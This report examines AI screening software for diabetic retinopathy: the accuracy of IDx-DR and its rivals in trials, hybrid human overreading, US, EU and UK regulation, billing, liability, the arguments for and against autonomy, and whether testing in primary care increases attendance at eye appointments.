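The two rows cover overlapping but different groups of patients, and the gap in sensitivity depends on a handful of cases. IDx-DR's confidence interval is also too narrow. It matches the result of a simple approximation that works badly near 100%, and an exact calculation gives a lower bound of about 77%.

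The specificity of 60.3% can't apply to the whole programme, because software with that specificity would flag about 40% of people without the disease, and IDx-DR flagged only 19% of everyone who got a result. The figure is low because of who came for an examination. About 44 of the 147 visits with a positive result led to an examination, compared with about 36 of the 629 with a negative result, so the sample had far too many false alarms and too few missed cases.

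Weighting the two groups by their actual size gives a specificity of about 89% and a sensitivity of about 80%, much closer to IDx-DR's results elsewhere. This correction is rough because it assumes that the patients who came for an examination were typical of others with the same result, and because the sensitivity depends on a single missed case among the 36.

Some of the false alarms may also have been real disease. In four of the 23, a closer look revealed a bleed that the in-person examination had not recorded. One of the others had a blocked retinal vein, which also needs an eye doctor's attention. Many disputed cases were hard to judge. Human readings of the same patient agreed well with each other when IDx-DR and the examination agreed (kappa 0.71), but barely more than chance when the two disagreed (kappa 0.06).

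One of the specialists who read photographs for the programme owned shares in Digital Diagnostics.

### How does hybrid reading work?

Dow and colleagues also propose a hybrid workflow, in which specialists overread some of the software's results:

1. IDx-DR analyses every patient's photographs.
2. Patients with a negative result return in 12 months, and no specialist looks at their photographs.
3. A specialist reads the photographs of patients with a positive result or no result.
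4. Patients see an eye doctor in person only if the specialist finds mtmDR or can't read the photographs.

At Stanford this would have meant reading photographs from about 590 of the 1,222 visits, just under half.

The researchers used results they already had to estimate the effect of having a specialist check IDx-DR's positives. A single experienced specialist confirmed all 21 correct positives and rejected 22 of the 23 false alarms. With this check, specificity rose to 98.2% (interval 94.6% to 100%) and PPV from 47.7% to 95.5%, while sensitivity stayed at 95.5%.

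Overreading only the positives cannot raise sensitivity, because nobody rereads the cases that the software missed, and it lowers sensitivity if the specialist rejects a correct positive. At Stanford that risk looks larger than one would expect from the headline figures. In five cases the panel saw no mtmDR in photographs that IDx-DR had correctly flagged. If the panel had done the overreading, those five patients would not have been referred, and sensitivity would have been 16 of 22, or 73%. According to the paper, the panel and the single specialist disagreed in only two of the 80 cases, which is hard to reconcile with these five.

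IDx-DR gave no result for 36.5% of visits, and one specialist judged 88.1% of the photographs from those visits readable. If that specialist read the photographs whenever IDx-DR gave no result, 95.6% of visits would produce a result. If a panel had to agree that the photographs were readable, the share would be about 92%. Both estimates use readings that specialists made during the programme.

At the German hospital in Karlsburg, by contrast, ophthalmologists could read very few of the photographs that IDx-DR had rejected. The software rejects all four photographs when one is poor, while a specialist can still use the other three, which may partly explain the difference. The Stanford specialists may also have been more willing to diagnose from a poor picture. Few of these patients had an in-person examination, so it isn't clear how often those readings were right.

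Hybrid reading also means that patients with a positive result no longer get a final answer before they leave the clinic, and that the programme again needs specialists to read photographs, though fewer of them.

### The EyeArt and AEYE-DS trials

*Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System* (2021) reports EyeArt's trial of 893 people at 15 primary care and eye care centres between April 2017 and May 2018. The trial scored each eye separately. Without drops, sensitivity for mtmDR was 95.5% (interval 92.4% to 98.5%) and specificity was 85.0% (82.6% to 87.4%). Unlike the American version of IDx-DR, EyeArt also reports vtDR separately, with a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 89.0%.

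AEYE Health published three studies of AEYE-DS, which needs only one photograph of each eye, in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, *Frontiers in Digital Health*, 25 August 2026). Operators with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures, and three readers at an independent centre graded stereo photographs and OCT scans.

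| Study | Camera | Enrolment | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1 | Topcon NW400 | 2020–21 | 93% (83% to 97%) | 91% (88% to 94%) |
| AEYE-2 | Optomed Aurora, handheld | Same period, some of the same people | 92% (79% to 97%) | 94% (90% to 96%) |
| AEYE-3 | Optomed Aurora, handheld | 2023 | 93% (80% to 97%) | 89% (85% to 92%) |

AEYE-1 and AEYE-2 included only about 890 different people. The "over 1,200 patients" in the paper's title includes the 317 people in AEYE-2 twice, because they had also taken part in AEYE-1. The percentages for AEYE-1 imply that 57 people had mtmDR and that the software flagged 53 of them.

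### Why the trials can't be ranked

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for AEYE Health, call AEYE-DS a next-generation system. They compare its 93% sensitivity with 86% to 87% for IDx-DR using "the exact same tabletop camera". The trials used the same camera model but differed in other respects.

| | IDx-DR | EyeArt | AEYE-DS (AEYE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 10 primary care practices | 15 primary care and eye care centres | 8 sites, including hospitals and research centres |
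| Earlier diagnosis of DR | Excluded | Not checked | Excluded |
| Who took the photographs | Newly trained clinic staff | Trained ophthalmic photographers | Newly trained operators |
| Camera | Topcon NW400 | Canon CR-2 | Topcon NW400 |
| Photographs per eye | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit scored | Person | Eye | Person |
| Share with mtmDR | 24.2% of people | Not comparable | 12.3% of people |
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 95.5% | 93.0% |
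| Specificity | 90.7% | 85.0% | 91.4% |
| Needed eye drops | 23.6% | 12.6% | About 12% |

A different mix of disease severity among patients could by itself reverse the ranking, because all the cases IDx-DR missed were at ETDRS level 35. About 69% of the people with mtmDR in its trial were at that level. If 40% had been, the same software would have had a sensitivity of about 93%. AEYE-DS also flagged everyone at level 43 or higher, so its sensitivity depends on the mix of patients in the same way.

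Scoring eyes instead of people also affects the comparison. A person gets a false alarm if the software wrongly flags either eye, so software that wrongly flags 15% of healthy eyes would wrongly flag between 15% and 28% of healthy people, depending on how often it makes the same mistake in both eyes. EyeArt's specificity for people would therefore probably be lower than 85%. Its sensitivity could be higher for people than for eyes, because the software has two chances to detect disease in someone who has it in both eyes.

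The difference in sensitivity could also be due to chance. IDx-DR detected 173 of 198 cases (87%) and AEYE-DS detected 53 of 57 (93%), and two equally good systems would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. The difference in how often patients needed eye drops is more persuasive, since both systems were tested with the same camera model, similar operators and the same limit of three attempts before dilation. A plausible reason for that difference is that AEYE-DS needs half as many photographs.

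### The Veterans Affairs comparison

Running several systems on the same photographs removes most of these problems. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) did this in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, using 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans screened at hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. They invited 23 companies, including IDx, and five completed the study: OphtAI, AirDoc, Eyenuk, Retina-AI Health and Retmarker. IDx was not among them, and the paper gives no reason.

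The five companies supplied seven algorithms. To encourage companies to take part, the researchers agreed not to reveal which company made each one, so the results are labelled only A to G. One of the seven had FDA authorisation. It must have been Eyenuk's, since IDx-DR was the only other authorised system at the time, but readers can't tell which letter it was.

Measured against the hospitals' original human grades, sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. The definition of "referable" was unusually broad. Under Veterans Affairs rules, it covered any DR, even a single microaneurysm, as well as ungradable photographs. Of the 8,465 referable visits, 46% had ungradable photographs, 39% had mild DR and only 15% had moderate or worse disease. An algorithm that missed half of the referable visits might therefore have missed very little serious disease. IDx-DR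 is designed to clear people with mild DR, so it would also have scored badly under this definition.

The researchers then had experts regrade a subset of 735 visits. Measured against the experts' grades, the hospitals' own graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4%. Only algorithm G matched them on both. Algorithms E and F had a higher sensitivity (92.7%) but raised more false alarms.

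The results for severe disease matter more. The human graders identified every case of moderate or worse DR in the readable photographs. Algorithms A, B and C did significantly worse, and A missed 25.6% of proliferative cases. Lee and colleagues considered this a serious safety hazard, particularly because all seven algorithms were already in clinical use or had regulatory approval. Because the algorithms were anonymized, a hospital couldn't use the warning to avoid algorithm A.

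The study also estimated how much such software would save if it read every photograph first and humans checked only the ones it flagged, much like Stanford's hybrid workflow. The three algorithms that matched human graders on moderate or worse disease would save $15 to $18 per visit if ophthalmologists did the checking, and $8 to $9 if optometrists did. These estimates assume that a human needs ten minutes per visit and leave out the cost of installing the software.

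### Newer comparisons

In *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms*, Grzybowski and Brona (2021) ran a small direct comparison of IDx-DR and a rival, Retinalyze, on photographs from a Polish screening programme. They deliberately chose an unrepresentative sample that included all the programme's referable cases. Such a sample can help to compare the two programs with each other, but it is a poor guide to how either would perform in a clinic.

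The largest comparison with named results dates from 2025. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested software on 201,438 visits to the screening programme in North East London. They gave 25 manufacturers 15 months to submit their software, and eight did. Digital Diagnostics was invited but did not take part.

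| System | Sensitivity, referable DR | Specificity | Sensitivity, proliferative DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 30.5% | 99.5% |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 | 98.2% | 60.2% | 99.4% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 39.9% | 97.5% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8% | 74.5% | 95.8% |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2% | 56.0% | 98.7% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.9% | 97.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 86.5% | 96.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 75.4% | 97.7% |

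No system did best on both of the first two measures. NEC's software found almost all referable disease but would have sent 73.5% of visits on to human graders, whereas MONA's would have sent 22.8%. The systems differed much less on proliferative DR. The programme's first-level human graders referred 95.8% of proliferative cases, but that figure probably overstates their accuracy because the final grade was based partly on their own grading.

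EyeArt's specificity was 60.2% in this study and 85.0% in its own trial. The English cutoff probably explains much of the difference. English graders don't count ETDRS level 35 as referable unless there are also signs of disease at the macula, so some of EyeArt's correct detections of mtmDR were counted as false alarms. But EyeArt also flagged 26.4% of visits in which the graders saw no DR, which the cutoff can't explain. That figure includes photographs that the software couldn't assess.

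If IDx-DR had taken part, the London study could have shown how well it works in South Asian patients, who made 78,415 of the visits. IDx-DR's pivotal trial had very few Asian participants. For the eight systems that did take part, sensitivity for moderate or worse DR typically varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups. False-positive rates varied more. EyeArt, for example, wrongly flagged 48.1% of Black patients' visits without referable DR and 35.8% of White patients'.

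## How do the rules differ when a clinician supervises the AI?

In the United States, the FDA regulates the software whether or not a clinician supervises it, but supervision changes what the company must prove. The maker of an assistive tool has to show that clinicians read images better with it than without it, while the maker of an autonomous device has to show how accurate the software is on its own. European device law doesn't make this distinction, but national screening programmes there often have people check the software's positive results.

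### How the FDA tests assistive software

Most computer-aided detection devices the FDA has authorised support a doctor's decision rather than replace it, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, an article on US radiology rules. One FDA rule, reproduced by FindLaw, covers software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Under that rule, the software is not meant to replace a radiologist's review or recommend a diagnosis. Another rule, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* in the eCFR, covers software that helps judge whether a lesion looks cancerous, and it leaves the diagnosis to the clinician.

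Both rules require the maker to show that the software improves "reader performance", meaning the accuracy of the clinicians who interpret the images. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on detection software, describes the usual experiment:

1. The company collects a set of images, often with extra diseased cases, and establishes the correct answer for each one.
2. Clinicians read the images without the software. For each image they make an ordinary clinical decision, such as whether to call the patient back, and then rate how suspicious it looks on a scale that may run to 100.
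3. The same clinicians read the same images with the software's marks. The two sessions are at least four weeks apart, so that the readers are less likely to remember the images.
4. The company compares the two sets of readings. The ratings give an AUC with and without the software, and the decisions give sensitivity and specificity.

If clinicians are meant to use the software as a second look, they see its marks right after their own reading instead of weeks later.

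The comparison measures the clinician and the software together, so software that is worse than the clinicians can still pass. Suppose that radiologists working alone find 80 of 100 cancers, and the software finds only 75, including eight that the radiologists missed. If they accept the software's marks on five of those eight, they now find 85. But software that finds 90 of the 100 adds nothing if the radiologists dismiss its marks.

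The main weakness of these studies is that they usually take place outside the clinic. According to the guidance, adding diseased cases will probably change how clinicians read. The mammography software that Keane and Topol cited shows that FDA approval does not guarantee a gain in everyday practice.

### Why the FDA scores autonomous software alone

The FDA would learn very little from a reader study of IDx-DR. The comparison group would be primary care staff reading retinal photographs without the software, and almost any software would do better than people with no training in the task. No one reads the photographs after the software does, so there is also no combined reading to measure. The patient receives the software's output as the result, so the pivotal trial compared that output directly with the reading centre's diagnosis.

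Assistive software must also undergo some testing without a clinician, and the rule for cancer software requires the results. A weak score can be acceptable for an assistive tool if clinicians still perform better with it, but an autonomous device's score is an estimate of how many patients will get a wrong answer.

Testing an autonomous device also has to cover more of the process. A reader study of a device that assists clinicians can start from stored images. IDx-DR's trial had to include newly trained operators, patients with narrow pupils and photographs that the software rejected, because no specialist would be in the clinic to handle the problems they caused.

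The FDA classifies both IDx-DR and the assistive cancer software as class II devices with special controls. Working without a clinician did not put IDx-DR in a higher risk class.

### Can a reviewing clinician take the software outside FDA rules?

Some software that clinicians use is not a medical device under US law, such as a program that matches a patient's diagnosis to the approved uses of a drug. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets all four of its criteria. One is that a health care professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A tool that shows an eye doctor the lesions it has found doesn't qualify, even if the doctor can check them, because the first criterion excludes any software that analyses a medical image.

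In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain how the agency interprets each criterion. The table applies that interpretation to two kinds of retinal software.

| Criterion for exemption | Tool that shows an eye doctor possible lesions | IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse a medical image or signal | Fails | Fails |
| Works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines | Fails | Fails |
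| Supports a professional's decision without giving a specific diagnosis or instruction | Could pass | Fails |
| Lets the professional review the basis for the recommendation and not rely mainly on it | Could pass | Fails |

The FDA issued the current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from 6 January, and lists it as final on its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), computer-aided detection and diagnosis functions fail the first criterion.

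The 2026 guidance relaxed the third criterion. When only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives just that one, as long as the software meets the other criteria. The FDA's example is a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a diagnosis. If the program also analyses the scan, it remains a regulated device. By the same logic, a program that used an eye doctor's recorded grade to suggest a date for the next visit might escape regulation, but one that worked out the grade from the photograph would not.

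Another reason for the agency to be careful about relying on a clinician's review is that people tend to trust automated suggestions too much, which researchers call automation bias. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Faruq and Deoras add that the bias gets worse when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has less time to consider other information.

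### What European law requires

IDx-DR has had the CE mark, which a product needs for sale in the European Union, since 2013. Ong and colleagues list it in class IIa, the second lowest of the EU's four risk classes for devices.

The current Medical Device Regulation has applied since 26 May 2021. Under its Rule 11, software that informs diagnostic decisions is in class IIa, or higher if a wrong decision could cause serious or irreversible harm. The class depends on the consequences of the decision, so assistive and autonomous products can be in the same class. Products with similar functions can also be in different classes. Ong and colleagues list EyeArt in class IIb, and 10 of the 35 eye-imaging products with European approval in class I.

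For a class IIa device, an independent organisation called a notified body inspects the maker's quality system and a sample of its technical files. The maker must keep its clinical evaluation up to date, monitor the device after it goes on sale, and update a safety report at least every two years. The FDA's special controls for IDx-DR do not include this kind of continuing study.

Babić, Tomić and colleagues (2026), in *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, write that IDx-DR has its CE mark under the current regulation. The 2013 mark must have come under the older directive, since the EU adopted the regulation only in 2017. Class IIa devices certified under the directive can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their makers meet certain conditions. A clinic therefore can't tell from the date of the mark which set of rules the present version has met.

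The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, adds rules on human oversight. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, as is the case for class IIa devices. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the right training and authority.

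Neither article requires a person to confirm every result. The Act requires that only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. IDx-DR could therefore probably remain autonomous in Europe, but it isn't clear who could oversee it in an office where nobody can read a retinal photograph. A primary care doctor can disregard a negative result when the patient reports blurred vision, but an eye specialist would have to reread a sample of the photographs to find out whether the software is making mistakes.

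These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the duties take effect will be covered only if their makers significantly change the design.

### Why the UK has not adopted automated grading

The UK accepts the CE mark, which allows a company to sell its software, but using the software in a national screening programme requires a separate decision. The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which advises ministers and the National Health Service, does not currently recommend automated grading in diabetic eye screening. The committee held a consultation on the question from 11 May to 3 August 2026 and is to consider the responses before it updates its recommendation (UK NSC, 2026).

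The proposal is for software to replace the first human grader in England, who now reads every set of photographs. A second grader would still read the sets that look abnormal or are unreadable, along with a random 10% of the normal ones, and a third would still settle disagreements.

The programme would still have human graders, but nobody would look at 90% of the photographs that the software cleared. For those patients the software would be as autonomous as IDx-DR. The main difference from an American clinic is that graders would check the other 10%, which would let the programme measure how often the software misses disease. About 2.7 million people attend screening in England each year, according to Babić and colleagues. If the software cleared half of them, graders would check about 135,000 negative results a year. In the earlier example of an American clinic testing 1,000 people, a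 10% sample would be about 76 results with two or three missed cases among them, too few to show whether the software is getting worse.

The UK NSC's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), the evidence review behind the consultation, found that some systems meet the committee's criteria for accuracy, but that the evidence does not yet meet its criteria for effectiveness in a whole programme or for value for money. The reviewers found no UK study of cost-effectiveness since 2020. They suggest testing the better systems in NHS services.

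In a London study, three systems (EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC) were about as sensitive as human graders for referable disease, including across age and ethnic groups. All three had lower specificity than the graders, which limits how much work they would save. Once the 10% sample is included, people would still read about 76% of visits with NEC's software and about 31% with MONA's, which missed more referable disease.

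The reviewers also ask how second-level graders would behave if the software sent them many more images of healthy eyes. People who see repeated false alarms may start to expect the next one to be false too. A study that compares software with graders on stored photographs can't detect this effect.

### Where software already works with human checks

Scotland's national programme has used software called iGradingM for more than a decade to sort photographs before anyone reads them. Human graders read every set in which it finds any DR or that it can't assess. Its threshold for sending photographs to a grader is much lower than the threshold for referral in IDx-DR, which clears people whose only sign is microaneurysms. A lower threshold makes missed cases less likely but gives the graders more to read. Even so, Babić and colleagues cite early data suggesting that such sorting can cut the graders'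 work by 40% to 50% without missing more referable disease.

Portugal's programme also uses software as the first grader. At first, ophthalmologists read the photographs remotely, but they became a bottleneck as the number of patients grew.

Babić and colleagues report that European programmes increasingly favour this kind of arrangement because it keeps a person involved while reducing the workload. Their plan for Croatia, which the health ministry is reviewing, would introduce AI only in its last phase, to sort photographs for human graders.

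Like Stanford's hybrid workflow, these checks mainly catch false alarms. To protect patients whom the software wrongly clears, a programme sets a low threshold, rereads a sample of negatives and invites everyone back. England and Scotland can reliably invite everyone back because they have national lists of people with diabetes. An American clinic that uses IDx-DR has to arrange its own reminders.

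### How American billing separates the categories

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, maintains the codes that clinics use to bill insurers. Since 2022 it has sorted medical software into three categories in its code book, according to how much of the work the software does.

| AMA category | What the software does | Who interprets the result | Example for retinal photographs |
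|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects something relevant without drawing a conclusion | Clinician | Marks spots that may be bleeds |
| Augmentative | Analyses or measures data to give a clinically meaningful output | Clinician | Estimates the probability of mtmDR for a grader |
| Autonomous | Interprets the data and reaches a conclusion | Software | IDx-DR |

Outside the code book, people often call both of the first two categories assistive, because a clinician interprets the images in each.

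The AMA also divides autonomous software into three levels. At the lowest level, the software offers a diagnosis or a plan, and nothing happens until a clinician acts on it. At the highest, the software starts the next step itself, and a clinician has to intervene to stop it. IDx-DR appears to fit the lowest level, since a physician still makes the referral. The AMA expects clinicians at this level to be able to contest the software's conclusion, but that is hard for a primary care doctor who can't read the photographs.

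The billing codes for retinal photographs follow the same division. Code 92227 covers photographs that clinical staff review remotely, and 92228 those that a physician or another qualified professional interprets remotely. Code 92229 covers autonomous analysis at the point of care, and clinics have been able to use it since January 2021. Digital Diagnostics' *Company Overview* dates the AMA panel's acceptance of the code to June 2019, 14 months after the FDA's decision on IDx-DR.

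Medicare's payment for billing code 92229 covers the clinic's expenses but not a physician's work, because no physician reads the photographs. A clinic that wanted a specialist to check IDx-DR's positive results would therefore have to pay for that reading some other way. Insurers also have a reason to accept the test. According to the company's timeline, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which rates American health plans, confirmed in July 2020 that an IDx-DR exam counts towards a plan's score for diabetic eye exams.

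### Who is responsible for a missed case?

When a clinician reads an image with the help of software, the clinician is normally responsible for the diagnosis. With IDx-DR, nobody in the primary care office has that responsibility. In 2019 the AMA took the position that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for harm caused directly by system failure or misdiagnosis, and should carry insurance for it. It reasoned that developers are best placed to manage these risks.

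Digital Diagnostics says that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms" and that it is unique in doing so. In *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review of how AI changes eye care, Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026) also call the arrangement exceptional. Most AI vendors disclaim liability and leave it with physicians.

The promise is valuable to clinics but has limits. Hanhart and colleagues describe it as contractual, so it settles whether the company or the clinic pays, and a patient would still have to win a claim. The company's statement covers only the performance of its algorithms, so a clinic would probably remain responsible for its own mistakes, such as testing someone who has floaters or failing to refer a patient with a positive result. The overview doesn't give the terms, such as whether payments are capped.

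European law is less settled. Babić and colleagues point out that EU countries have no agreed legal framework for a diagnosis that AI misses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will help somewhat by treating software as a product, so a maker can be liable for a defect without having been negligent. It also lets courts presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. The directive applies only to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

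### The case for autonomy

Digital Diagnostics makes the most direct case for leaving the clinician out. It argues that the patient gets a result before going home, no specialist has to read the photographs, and the clinic doesn't have to phone people days later. The company has a commercial interest in this view, but there is independent evidence for the value of an immediate answer.

In a randomised trial in Tanzania, people screened with a different AI system were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist appointment as those who had ordinary screening, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). According to a Xinhua report on the Chinese news site 焦作网 (*AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗*, 2026), the trial covered 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Among those who needed a referral, 35.9% in the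 AI group saw an eye doctor within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% in the ordinary screening group.

The researchers think part of the difference came from timing. Staff could discuss the AI's result with the patient face to face, whereas patients in the ordinary group often waited weeks for a phone call. A human grader who answered within the hour might have had a similar effect, though few health systems could staff that. The finding therefore supports fast results more than it supports autonomy.

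The other main argument is the shortage of readers. Babić and colleagues say training a non-medical grader takes 12 to 18 months. They expect graders in Croatia to average 3.2 minutes per patient, taking two minutes for a negative result and five for a positive one. For 400,000 patients a year, that is about 21,000 hours of reading, which they equate to 20 ophthalmologists working 22 hours a week.

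Their figures also show that sorting by software reduces graders' work by less than it reduces their number of patients, because negative patients are quicker to grade. An average of 3.2 minutes implies that about 40% of patients are positive. If software perfectly removed the other 60%, graders would have only about 38% less work. A fully autonomous test removes all of this reading, but its false alarms go to eye doctors instead.

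Grayson Armstrong, an ophthalmologist at Mass General Brigham in Boston, made a related argument about fairness at the American Academy of Ophthalmology's October 2026 meeting, saying that people would assume a city like Boston has enough doctors and technology to deal with health disparities (Bonavitacola, 2026, *AAO 2026*). Hanhart and colleagues similarly think autonomous screening most benefits communities without retinal specialists.

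### The case for supervision

Hunfeld and colleagues, who tested IDx-DR at a hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, want a physician to keep supervising it, mainly because of false positives. Hanhart and colleagues also stress false positives, estimating that only 12% to 51% of positive results are correct where 10% to 15% of patients have the disease. The lower figure seems too pessimistic for IDx-DR, whose accuracy in the trial implies that about 48% would be correct at a prevalence of 10%. Overreading solved this problem at Stanford, where a specialist's check removed nearly all the false positives.

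Other eye diseases are a stronger reason for a person to look at the photographs. A trained reader looking for DR may also notice a damaged optic nerve or signs of macular degeneration. But to catch these diseases in everyone, the reader has to see all the photographs, including those of people without DR. In the pivotal trial, IDx-DR flagged only about half of the people with possible signs of glaucoma or macular degeneration, so a specialist who checked only the positive results would not have seen the photographs of the other half. The hybrid systems that save the most work therefore lose much of this benefit.

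One argument for supervision is accountability: someone who understands the disease should answer for each diagnosis. Hanhart and colleagues accept the concern but warn that supervision can create "liability sinks", in which clinicians take the blame for AI decisions they have little power over. A grader who has seconds to approve each result and usually finds the software right is in roughly that position. A patient may benefit less from such a check than from a manufacturer that accepts responsibility for the software's mistakes.

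Hanhart and colleagues also worry that supervision could gradually lose its value. Doctors learn to read retinas by examining thousands of them, and trainees who rely on the software's grades may never learn to recognise when a result looks wrong.

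## Does testing in primary care bring more people to eye care?

Clinics that use IDx-DR examine the eyes of more of their patients with diabetes. People who learn on the spot that the test found disease also seem more likely to see an eye doctor, but the evidence for that is weaker. None of the studies measured whether patients kept more of their sight. The FDA based its 2018 decision on the hope of reaching people who skip eye examinations, and almost all the evidence on this question came later.

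Much of the evidence comes from Johns Hopkins Medicine in Baltimore. Abràmoff, who has been an investor, director and consultant at Digital Diagnostics, is an author of all three Johns Hopkins studies described here.

### The ACCESS trial

Wolf and colleagues tested IDx-DR in a randomised trial called ACCESS, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. In 2021 and 2022 they enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a children's diabetes centre. All had diabetes, no known DR and no eye examination in the previous six months. The US label doesn't cover anyone under 22, so a retina specialist reread every photograph.

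The researchers randomly assigned 81 participants to an IDx-DR test at the same visit, without eye drops. The other 83 got a referral to an eye doctor, a scripted explanation of why an eye exam mattered and a handout on how to arrange one.

All 81 people in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months. The researchers left out one person who had joined another eye study by mistake. The design nearly guaranteed the AI group's result, because the AI test took place at the enrollment visit and counted as a completed examination. The referral group's 22% is more informative. The researchers had expected about 60% of that group to complete an examination.

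IDx-DR reported disease in 25 of the 81. These participants heard the result immediately, along with a scripted explanation of what to do next, and 16 of them (64%, interval 43% to 81%) saw an eye doctor within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% in the referral group, but people in that group knew only that they were due for a check. Among all participants, 16 of 81 (20%) saw an eye doctor after the AI test and 18 of 83 (22%) after a referral.

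IDx-DR did not send more people to eye doctors in this trial, but it may have sent people who needed to go. Judged against the specialist's rereading, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that 10 of its 25 positives were correct. At most ten of the 16 who went therefore had disease by that standard, whereas none of the 18 who went in the referral group were found to have it. If disease was equally common in both groups, about ten people in the referral group had it too, and either they did not go or the eye doctors missed it. With such small numbers, chance could also explain this, since a random 18 of the 83 people in the referral group would include none of those ten about one time in 14.

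### Adult clinics at Johns Hopkins

Johns Hopkins began installing IDx-DR in some of its primary care clinics in 2020. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared clinics that had the software by 2021 with clinics that never had it. The study covered more than 17,000 adults with diabetes each year. The table shows the share who had an eye examination that year.

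| Patients | Clinics with IDx-DR, 2019 | Clinics with IDx-DR, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.1% | 54.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| Black | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| Insured by Medicaid | 30.2% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 31.6% |

After adjustment for differences between the patients, the rate rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the clinics with IDx-DR (interval 5.2 to 10.1). At clinics with 5,580 patients, that is roughly 420 more people examined a year. An IDx-DR test counted as an examination, so the gain shows that patients took the test when their clinic offered it. Huang and colleagues did not measure how many patients with a positive result then saw an ophthalmologist.

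The clinics were not randomly assigned, and the comparison spans the pandemic, so clinics that adopted the software might have recovered faster anyway. The rise among Black patients is still hard to dismiss, because it was large and more than 2,600 Black patients attended these clinics. The evidence that the widest gap between racial groups shrank, from 37.3 to 20.5 points, is much weaker, because the two groups used to measure that gap in 2019 had only 25 and 15 people. Asian patients saw almost no gain, and nearly half of all patients at the clinics with IDx-DR still had no examination in 2021.

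Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 adults who attended the Wilmer Eye Institute, the Johns Hopkins eye centre. Primary care doctors had referred 3,352 of them, and the other 393 came after an AI test that was positive or gave no result. Black patients made up 64.9% of the AI group and 44.4% of the doctor-referred group, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026). The association between AI testing and attendance by Black patients remained after adjustment for social and clinical differences (p = 0.02).

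These percentages describe who was in each group. They don't measure the chance of receiving a referral, as the press release claims, because everyone in the study had already attended. Nor does the study show what share of flagged patients attended. Where the software was installed could explain much of the gap, since in 2021 Black patients made up 47.5% of patients at the clinics with IDx-DR and 32.5% elsewhere. Black Americans also have higher rates of DR, so any test that refers people mainly on a positive result will refer proportionally more of them. High blood pressure and kidney disease were more common in the AI group too, which fits this explanation.

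Leong and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and advise caution. They found no difference for patients with Medicaid, but only two or three people in the AI group had it, too few for an informative comparison.

### Do people keep the appointment?

In *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (2026), Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues pooled six studies of how many people attended an eye appointment after a referral. Only two of the studies used IDx-DR.

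| System | Country | Comparison group | Attended, AI group | Attended, comparison group | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (ACCESS) | United States | Referral without a test | 64% | 22% | 6 months |
| IDx-DR (Stanford) | United States | Specialists read the photographs later | 35.5% | 12.0% | 90 days |
| EyeArt | United States | Referral without a test | 55.4% | 18.7% | 12 months |
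| Cybersight AI | Rwanda | Result after 3 to 5 days | 51.5% | 39.6% | 12 months |
| DeepDR | China | Human graders | 77.8% | 58.4% | 2 weeks |
| ARDA | Thailand | Human graders | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% | Not specified |

(Leigh and colleagues give both figures for the Thai comparison group.)

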